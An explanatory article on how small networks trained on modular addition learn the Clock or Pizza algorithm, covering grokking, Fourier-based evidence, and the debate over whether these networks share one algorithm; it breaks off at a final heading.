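# The Clock and the Pizza: how networks trained on one task can learn different algorithms, and how far an explanation of one network holds for others

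## Modular addition and the Clock algorithm

The Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms that small neural networks learn when trained on modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out in detail how one such network does the sum. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained many similar networks and found that only some use that method, which they named the Clock. Others use the Pizza, and some use neither. Small changes in architecture, width or random starting weights can change which of the two algorithms a network learns, although all the networks they compared reach perfect accuracy. A mechanistic explanation, which aims to describe the steps by which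 a network's weights turn inputs into outputs, can therefore be correct for one network and wrong for another that has nearly the same design and gives the same answers.

### The parts of the network

Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer. Its input is three symbols: the numbers a and b, and an equals sign. The network represents each number with an embedding, a learned vector of 128 values. Attention then brings information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each of its four "heads" takes a weighted average of the vectors at the two number positions, with weights that depend on the input.

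The MLP then multiplies the result by a matrix to get 512 values, called neurons, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Further matrices turn the neurons into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

Most of these steps only scale and add, which is not enough for modular addition because the sum wraps around at p. The network can get the nonlinearity it needs from attention, which multiplies weights that depend on the input by contents that also depend on the input, or from the ReLU.

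### The Clock, step by step

The algorithm first places each number on a circle. The embedding of a number a contains the pair (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers sit in their usual order, as on a clock. With k = 14 and p = 113, each number lies 14 places further round than the one before.

Next the network adds the two angles. It has no direct access to them, only to their sines and cosines, so it relies on the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

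cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Adding the angles also reduces the sum modulo p. If a + b is p or more, the extra p adds k full turns to the angle, so the point is the same as for a + b − p. Each term on the right-hand side is the product of a factor that depends on a and one that depends on b, so the Clock needs some form of multiplication.

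The last step scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A third identity shows why this is cheap:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so the network needs only to scale and add.

To compute 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, the Clock algorithm places the numbers 30° apart on a circle. The number 8 is at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine about −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with cosine −1 and sine 0. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°, which is equivalent to 240° + 180° = 420°. The answer is 2, because that candidate is at 60° and gets the highest score, cos(0°) = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score about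 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

A single circle is enough in principle, but with p = 113 the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and a candidate eight places away scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues explain that adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. At k = 35 the same wrong candidate scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel, while the right answer scores 1 on each circle. With the five frequencies in their network weighted equally, the right answer totals 5 and the candidate eight places away totals about 1.4.

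### The evidence from one network

With p = 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs (a, b). Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) and tested on the rest. They used weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero throughout training.

The first clue Nanda and colleagues found was that the embeddings were periodic. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves, which for p = 113 can have 56 distinct frequencies. The embeddings had sizeable components at only six of these. Later parts of the network used five, which they call the key frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Many algorithms could use periodic inputs, so this alone does not establish that the network uses the Clock.

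Stronger evidence comes from the combined matrix that maps neurons to logits, which reduces almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The projection of the neuron activations onto the cosine direction for k = 14 is 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which matches the form of the first identity above, with almost equal coefficients. The other nine directions give similar results. A weighted sum of the five terms cos(w(a+b−c)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs. Individual neurons are also regular, though less so. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variance.

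A formula can fit well and still miss what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the computation and recorded the effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, while guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give about 4.7.

- Replacing the 433 neurons' values with the fitted formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
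- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%.
- Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing.

The third result is the most persuasive. If the unexplained 5% of the logits contained a second working method, deleting it should have hurt.

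The location of the multiplication is less clear-cut than the three-step summary suggests. Nanda and colleagues place it in the attention and MLP layers together. In two of the four heads, the share of attention that goes to the input *a* varies as a wave. It multiplies embedding components of the same frequency, k = 35 in one head and k = 52 in the other, to give the products that the identities require. The other two heads mainly strengthen the signal at all five frequencies, so on this account the products for k = 14, 41 and 42 have to arise in the MLP. Zhong and colleagues describe the Clock more narrowly and treat attention's ability to carry out the multiplication as crucial. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise gives multiplication through attention as the example of what a Clock needs.

 
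In the terms of that paper, the Clock requires second-order interactions, meaning products of the two embeddings.

### Grokking and its three phases

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the network to understand grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In the modular-addition network, accuracy on the training pairs soon reaches 100%, while accuracy on the other pairs stays low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbs to nearly 100%.

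To track what changes in between, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key-frequency terms in the logits, so it falls as the Clock becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they delete the key frequencies. This deletion barely raises the loss if the network has memorized its answers, but raises it more if the network relies on the Clock.

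During memorization, from epoch 0 to about 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, so the network is fitting its examples without the Clock. Circuit formation follows, up to about epoch 9,400. Training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network is shifting its training answers from memory to the Clock. In the cleanup phase, from 9,400 to about 14,000, the weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops, after the network has already built the Clock. Nanda and colleagues attribute these changes to weight decay, which removes the memorized solution once the Clock, which needs smaller weights, can replace it.

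Both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Their networks also never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a restraint on training. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this kind of failure to rounding errors. Once the correct logit is far above the others, the computer rounds the small remaining terms away and learning stalls. With a loss calculation that avoids this problem, their networks grokked addition modulo 113 without weight decay, even as the weights grew.

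The boundaries between phases also vary. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also count three stages in a two-layer network without attention, but one is memorization and two are generalization. Test loss in their run drops sharply while the weights are still growing, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network the weights were already shrinking before the drop.

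Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that identifying the circuit in a finished network does not explain why training finds these circles. They analyze two-layer networks with small starting weights and derive the waves from the training data. In their analysis, the frequencies grow almost independently of one another, and the starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate a neuron.

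### How far Nanda and colleagues extended the result

The detailed evidence above comes from one training run. Nanda and colleagues repeated the main checks on four more runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. All four networks used the same algorithm, but each had a different set of three or four key frequencies instead of five. Deleting those frequencies again raised the loss above that of random guessing.

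They then varied the share of pairs used for training, the number of layers, the prime p and the type of regularization. In some networks they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The table gives the results for the networks that learned to generalize. Its last column shows the share of the variance in the logits explained by a sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) terms.

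| Networks | Number | Key frequencies in each | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, p = 113, 40–90% of pairs | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% |
| Two layers, p = 113 | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% |
| One layer, p = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% |
| One layer, p = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% |
| Dropout at 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% |
| Dropout at 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% |

From these results Nanda and colleagues conclude that every model they trained with weight decay that generalizes correctly implements "some variation of the Fourier multiplication algorithm", their name for the Clock. They make this claim only about the small transformers they examined, and the word "variation" allows for differences even among those. The fit also varies between networks. Among those trained with weight decay, the lowest share of variance explained is 63.9%, for a network trained on 80% of the pairs.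 They also trained networks with p = 401, which generalized at once without grokking, but did not report the fit for these.

The checks across networks cover the embeddings, the neurons and the logits. Nanda and colleagues traced the multiplication through individual attention heads only in the main run. The table is therefore weaker evidence about how the other networks form their products than about how they use those products afterwards.

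Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first published the algorithm in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. In a later review of that post, Nanda wrote that the techniques are very specific to modular addition and of little use on real models, and that some details of even this small network remained unclear. Another limit was that all the transformers in the table had ordinary learned attention. Zhong and colleagues later held attention constant.

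## How the Pizza algorithm works

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, which they call Model A and Model B. In Model A attention is constant, so both input positions get the same weight whatever the numbers are. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Both add numbers modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs, and Zhong and colleagues trained them on a random 80% of those pairs. Model B learns the Clock. Constant attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply one by the other, and Model A learns the Pizza. (The opening of the paper's fourth section swaps the two labels by mistake.)

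### From the midpoint to the answer

The Pizza starts as the Clock does, with each number a on a circle at the angle wa. The network then averages the two embeddings, which gives the point halfway between them. Two more identities from trigonometry locate this midpoint:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint is therefore the point on the circle at angle w(a+b)/2, multiplied by cos(w(a−b)/2). Its direction depends on the sum of the inputs, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. The answer lies at the angle w(a+b), so the network still has to double the midpoint's angle.

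Doubling the midpoint's angle also gives the right answer when cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative. The midpoint then lies 180° away from w(a+b)/2, and twice 180° is a full turn. Modulo 12 with k = 1, for example, 2 + 3, 1 + 4 and 0 + 5 have midpoints at 75°, while 6 + 11, 7 + 10 and 8 + 9 have midpoints at 255°. All six sums equal 5, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to the line for any other answer form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

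Doubling an angle takes a nonlinear step, but absolute values are enough for it, because of an approximation that holds for every angle t:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. The same formula with t turned by 45° approximates sin 2t. An MLP can easily produce absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The last step is the same as in the Clock, and it gives each candidate answer c the logit

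|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the same for every c, so it does not change which candidate scores highest, but it shrinks all the scores when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric linear combination of the two inputs' sines and cosines contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). A network that begins by adding the embeddings therefore has this weakness on each circle, whatever its MLP does next.

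### Three sums modulo 12

To compute 8 + 6 with k = 1, the Pizza takes the midpoint between 240° and 180°, which is (−0.75, −0.43). This point lies in the direction 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. Using absolute values gives a cosine part of 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 and a sine part of 0.61, which puts the doubled point at about 63° instead of 60°. The answer is still 2, because 63° is much closer to 60° than to 90°, the position of 3.

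The sign of the multiplier matters for the sum 1 + 11. The inputs are at 30° and 330°, so their midpoint is at 0°, although w(a+b)/2 is 180°. The two directions are opposite because the multiplier is −0.87. Doubling either 0° or 180° gives 0°, so the answer is 0. The sum 5 + 7 has the same answer, but its midpoint is at 180°.

The method fails for 1 + 7. The inputs are at 30° and 210°, directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, and every candidate scores zero. The midpoints of 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also at the centre, so no later step can distinguish the three sums, even though their answers are different (8, 10 and 0).

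### The evidence from Model A

The extra factor makes the two algorithms easy to compare by their logits for the correct answer. The Clock's formula gives 1 for every input pair, while the Pizza's gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the correct logit for all pairs, Model A's values depended clearly on a − b and were roughly constant among pairs with the same difference. Model B's values did not show this pattern.

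Each network uses several circles at once, which blurs the pattern. Zhong and colleagues separated the circles with a procedure they call circle isolation. They kept only two principal components of the embeddings (the directions along which the embeddings vary most), which form a single circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, Model A answers 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy drops to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy does not vary with a − b.

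"The Clock and the Pizza" then compares both formulas with all 205,379 logits that Model A produces, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer. For each of the model's three main circles (frequencies 17, 3 and 44), the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% is not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

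Model B fits the Clock formula less closely than Model A fits the Pizza formula. With one circle isolated, Model B's correct logits vary with a + b, which the Clock does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but that the final scoring step becomes imprecise when it has only one circle. Their evidence that Model A departs from the Clock is therefore stronger than their evidence that Model B follows it exactly.

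### How several circles work together

Because 59 is odd, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other on Model A's circles, but some pairs come close, and which pairs do depends on the frequency. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with k = 17, where the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is only 0.03. The factor is 0.53 on the circle with k = 3 and 0.34 on the one with k = 44, so those two circles can still determine the answer when the network adds the logits together. Model A's accuracy rises from 32.8% to 91.4% with the first six principal components, which form three circles. Model B reaches 100% with six components.

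Zhong and colleagues also found that each of Model A's three main circles has a companion with twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency turns half a turn into a full turn, so numbers that were opposite each other now coincide. In the failed case of 1 + 7 modulo 12, both inputs are at 60° on the circle with k = 2, and so is their midpoint. The output weights reverse its direction, which gives 240°, the position of 8 on the original circle. In general, if w belongs to the main circle, the accompanying pizza adds this term to the logit of c:

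−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

The midpoint on the companion circle already has the angle w(a+b), up to sign, so this term needs no absolute values. For opposite inputs, −cos(w(a−b)) equals 1, and the term supplies the full score that the main circle lacks. For inputs close together, this factor is near −1, so the term lowers the right answer's score, but the main circle's contribution to that score is then largest.

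It is unclear how much the companions contribute in the finished Model A. Its accuracy is 100% with all six circles and 16.7% with the three companions alone. Zhong and colleagues report 99.7% for the three main circles, which an appendix describes as the accuracy after removing the companions. They do not explain why this differs from the 91.4% for the first six principal components. A likely explanation is that removing the companions leaves smaller components of the embeddings in place, while keeping only six components deletes everything else.

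Zhong and colleagues suggest that the accompanying circles matter more early in training and that weight decay later shrinks them. In a constant-attention network trained for only 600 epochs, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

### Inside the MLP

In the version of the Pizza above, four absolute values, or eight ReLU units, would be enough to double the angle on one circle, but networks use many more. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a different network, which has no attention and adds the embeddings before two hidden layers. For one of its circles, 44 units in the first hidden layer double the angle. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the two coordinates of the added embeddings, plus a constant, and applies ReLU. When the added embeddings point in the direction t (in radians), the weighted total of the 44 units is close to 8 cos(2t + 2), which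 is the cosine of the doubled angle apart from a scale and a fixed offset in the angle. The second ReLU layer was unnecessary, as accuracy stayed at 100% without it.

The formula for these 44 units contains 176 fitted numbers for a single output direction, and it does not explain why the total is correct. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross) reprints the formula under the label "Brute-force". *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers a shorter explanation, based on constant-attention transformers with p = 59 and 512 neurons.

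In the network they studied most closely, almost every neuron has one main frequency. Its input is a wave with some phase φ, meaning a shift along the circle, and its output weights form a wave with the phase 2φ. Apart from a scale that depends on a − b, the neuron adds this amount to the logit of c:

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ)

For a single neuron this is a poor guide to the answer. If a network had a neuron at every possible phase, however, the total would be an integral with an exact solution:

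∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over one full turn and equals the Clock's score times a constant. A real network has neurons at only some phases, so Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the expression at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the neuron's weights. The rectangles' total area approximates the integral. The approximation works best when the phases are spread evenly around the circle.

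The actual error in this network is 3–5% of the average size of the integral. Yip and colleagues also derived upper limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the layer on every input. These limits range from 48% to 70%. Any limit below 100% means the explanation captures something about the layer, but these are far above the actual error. Yip and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

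They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks have 358 circles in total, and the measured errors were all below 10% for 295 of the circles (82%). By their measure, the phases were roughly evenly spread in only 54 of the 100 networks. The integral therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all of them.

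Other work supports parts of this account:

- *Model A itself.* *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined its neurons and found three clusters. One has the frequency 15, which gives the same circle as 44 in the opposite direction.
- *Networks without training.* *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* describes a network modulo 113 with separate weights for the two inputs, in which a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Neurons built to this rule with random frequencies and phases, and no training, gave over 95% accuracy with 256 neurons and 100% with 512.
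- *The role of the absolute value.* He and colleagues also found doubled phases in their networks, here with p = 23. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is no better than guessing.

The last result follows from the geometry. Squaring doubles the angle exactly, because cos²t − sin²t = cos 2t. Functions such as x and x³ change sign when the midpoint moves to the other side of the centre, so they would give opposite values for 1 + 11 and 5 + 7, although both sums equal 0 modulo 12.

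He and colleagues also worked out what happens to the Pizza's weakness when a network uses every frequency equally and has evenly spread phases. For a network that squares its inputs, the factor in front of the Clock's score becomes cos²(w(a−b)/2), and the product splits into three waves:

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

Summed over all frequencies, these give a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, that are half as high. The network still outputs the right answer, but adding more circles does not remove the false peaks.

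In Yip and colleagues' main network, the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance in the complete logits, and the Pizza formula explains 86%. To find out why the Clock fits better, they split ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. For the logits that come from the absolute-value part alone, the Pizza formula explains 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The complete logits differ from these because the neurons' inputs also contain weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which add the same term as an accompanying pizza. This term makes the logits depend less on a − b. If it had a quarter of the main term's weight, for example, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) would range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1.

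Circle isolation removes the doubled frequency, which helps to explain why the Pizza formula did so much better in Zhong and colleagues' test. They also used much stronger weight decay (2, compared with 0.01), which may have weakened Model A's companion frequencies. A network can thus double the angle of a midpoint, as the Pizza requires, and still produce logits that look almost like a Clock's.

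## Whether Clock and Pizza networks run different algorithms

Model A and Model B answer every pair correctly, so whether they run different algorithms depends on what else has to match. Four standards are possible:

- *Same answers.* The networks give the same output for every input. All the networks compared here meet this standard.
- *Same pattern of logits.* Their scores also rise and fall in the same way from one input pair to another.
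- *Same intermediate representation.* The values partway through the computation, such as those entering the MLP, form the same geometric shape.
- *Same abstract procedure.* The networks follow the same general plan, even if their weights carry out the steps differently.

Zhong and colleagues classify the networks by their pattern of logits, and define the Pizza by its factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, regardless of how the MLP doubles the angle. A group led by Gavin McCracken and Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja at McGill University instead compares representations and abstract procedures, and argues that all these networks share one algorithm. Their paper *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* says the Clock and the Pizza had become an influential counterexample to universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features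 and circuits.

The two groups disagree about which standard to use and about the factual question of whether learned attention adds the angles before the MLP runs.

### Two measures for telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues classify networks with two numbers. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction of change that raises the logit fastest. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and candidate answer c.

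The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either has the same effect, and the cosine between their gradients averages 1. For the Clock, differentiating the logit formula gives a gradient at the angle w(c−b) for a and at w(c−a) for b. The cosine between them is cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logit depends on the difference between the inputs:

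distance irrelevance = (average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) ÷ (spread of correct logits over all pairs)

"Spread" here means standard deviation. The ratio is 0 if the difference alone determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference has almost no influence.

| | Exact Pizza | Model A | Model B | Exact Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
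| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because an exact Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, which makes both spreads zero. For a trained Clock, distance irrelevance therefore describes how the network departs from an exact Clock. Model B's value of 0.85 means that its correct logits vary, but most of this variation does not depend on a − b. Its gradient symmetricity is about a third of the way from the exact Clock's value to the exact Pizza's.

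The cutoff between the algorithms is a matter of judgment. Zhong and colleagues say distance irrelevance is typically 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock, but they draw the boundary in their plots at 0.6. If the two measures conflict, they treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

### Why a good fit cannot decide

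A simpler test would be to check how well each formula fits the logits, but the two formulas are too similar for that. For one circle, let x = w(a−b) and y = w(a+b−c). The Pizza's logit is |cos(x/2)| cos y, and the Clock's is cos y. Over all candidate answers, y covers the circle evenly whatever x is, so both logits average zero and the cos y parts cancel from their squared correlation. This leaves the share of an exact Pizza's variance that the Clock formula explains:

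(average of |cos(x/2)|)² ÷ (average of cos²(x/2)) = (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

Correlation is symmetric, so the Pizza formula, rescaled for the best fit, also explains 81% of the variance in an exact Clock's logits. Scaling both sets of logits to the same variance, as Zhong and colleagues do, gives about 80%.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found the same overlap numerically. Each formula explained 0.81 of the variance in artificial logits built from the other. They were studying how the learning rule (the optimizer and the method that assigns error signals to neurons) affects the solution a network learns. To check for the Pizza, they fitted the Clock formula, then added the Pizza formula. This explained another 19% of the variance in artificial Pizza logits, but at most another 0.12% in their trained networks. Distance irrelevance was above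 0.97 for every learning rule that produced grokking.

These results rule out the Pizza's logit pattern but are weaker evidence for the Clock. For every learning rule except one, the Clock formula explains only 42–68% of the variance in the logits. Sager and colleagues found little agreement between training runs in the remaining variance, which is evidence against a second algorithm common to all of them. In the networks where they tested it, the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly.

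These networks have no attention, and they receive the two inputs side by side instead of adding their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues had already trained a similar network that concatenates the two embeddings. It also had very high distance irrelevance, although its logits on single circles did not quite match a Clock's. High distance irrelevance may therefore mean only that a network never added the embeddings, not that attention multiplied them.

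### How attention and width shift the boundary

To find out what makes a network learn one pattern or the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced the attention rate α, which runs from 0 to 1. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1. Attention is constant at α = 0, as in Model A, and fully learned at α = 1, as in Model B. They trained one-layer transformers with embeddings of length 128 (the network's width) at random attention rates. In further runs they also varied the width from 32 to 512, or used two to four layers. They kept only runs that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, which most did.

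The one-layer networks with circular embeddings learned the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high rates. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line when plotted against attention rate and width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

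Following this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with fully learned attention. After several tries they obtained one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which is a Pizza by both measures. Learned attention therefore allows the Clock but does not guarantee it. This one result does not show how common such networks are.

Zhong and colleagues also describe a continuous change between the Pizza and the Clock, and propose that some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In one run with fully learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded. The shift from Pizza to Clock persisted when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input as Nanda and colleagues had done.

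### Networks without circular embeddings

The boundary applies to only a minority of the successful networks. Of the one-layer transformers, 34.31% had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. In other networks, plots of the embeddings' principal components showed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

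Their test for circular embeddings is strict. For each of the first four principal components, it measures how much of the variation a single wave accounts for, and the average must be at least 99.5%. A network with three perfect waves and a fourth component at 97% averages 99.25% and fails. The "non-circular" group can therefore include networks whose embeddings are nearly circular.

An appendix to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation for the odd shapes. The McGill group took the Fourier transform of each principal component and found that two components with the same frequency form a circle when plotted against each other, while two with different frequencies form a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by plotting one wave against another. The group says this settles all the open questions about non-circular embeddings.

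It explains the looping curves well but not the low scores. The circularity test examines each component separately, so two pure waves with different frequencies would both score 100%. A network fails only if individual components mix waves of different frequencies. This can happen without any change of algorithm, because principal component analysis has no unique way to separate two circles of about equal size and may return blends of them. It is still a conjecture that this blending accounts for most of the failed networks.

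### One abstract procedure

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem splits a calculation with a large modulus into separate calculations with smaller ones. Because 12 = 3 × 4, for example, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify a number modulo 12. The sum 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 in both cases. Of the numbers from 0 to 11, those that leave 2 on division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 on division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 equals 2 modulo 12.

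Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. A prime modulus such as 59 does not allow this split, so the McGill group uses approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one frequency's circle. With k = 17 and p = 59, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 59. The numbers 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34 therefore form an approximate coset around 20. A neuron with this frequency responds to a stretch of the circle instead of a single number. Different frequencies give different sets of candidates, and combining these sets identifies the right answer.

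The group also estimates how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For fixed δ and ρ, the required number of frequencies grows in proportion to log p. With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln p, where ln p is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. The derivation relies on approximations, and other choices of δ and ρ would give different numbers. Experiments also showed logarithmic growth, with moduli up to about 4,000 for both kinds of transformer and about 5,000 for MLPs.

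Networks can share an abstract procedure and still run different algorithms at a lower level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* itself allows for "very different pizza or clock circuits" that compute the same features. The abstract description is also easy to satisfy, since any neuron whose input is a wave responds to an approximate coset.

In the first MLP layer, the input to almost every neuron is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, even in transformers with learned attention. The group calls these "simple neurons". Their inputs contain none of the products that the Clock needs.

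### A disc inside a Clock network

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, which the same group presented at the conference ICLR in 2026, works out what simple neurons imply. The input to one such neuron is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are its phases for the two numbers. If each neuron has the same phase for both, this equals

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

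All neurons with this frequency then depend on only two quantities, the coordinates of the added embeddings. Over all input pairs, these coordinates fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases instead vary independently, the neurons depend on four quantities, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b turns the torus into the disc.

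Neither case gives the Clock's circle, where all pairs with the same sum share one point. The theorem therefore rules out a completed Clock at this stage if the neurons are simple and their phases follow one of these two patterns.

To check the phases, the McGill group trained 703 networks of each of four types: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, MLPs that add the embeddings, and MLPs that join them end to end. For each neuron, they found the input pair that activates it most. If the neuron's two phases are equal, this pair has a = b. The pairs clustered around a = b in both types of transformer but were widely scattered in the MLPs that join the embeddings. The group compared these distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was about 0.03 between the two types of transformer and 0.17 between the learned-attention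 transformers and the MLPs that join the embeddings.

The most direct evidence comes from the trained models that Zhong and colleagues released. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the McGill group examined the frequency-21 neurons in Model B, the original example of a Clock. Two principal components explain more than 99% of the variance in these neurons' inputs, and the input pairs form a disc almost identical to the one in Model A. Differences in training cannot explain this result, because it comes from the original network.

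### How far the case for one algorithm goes

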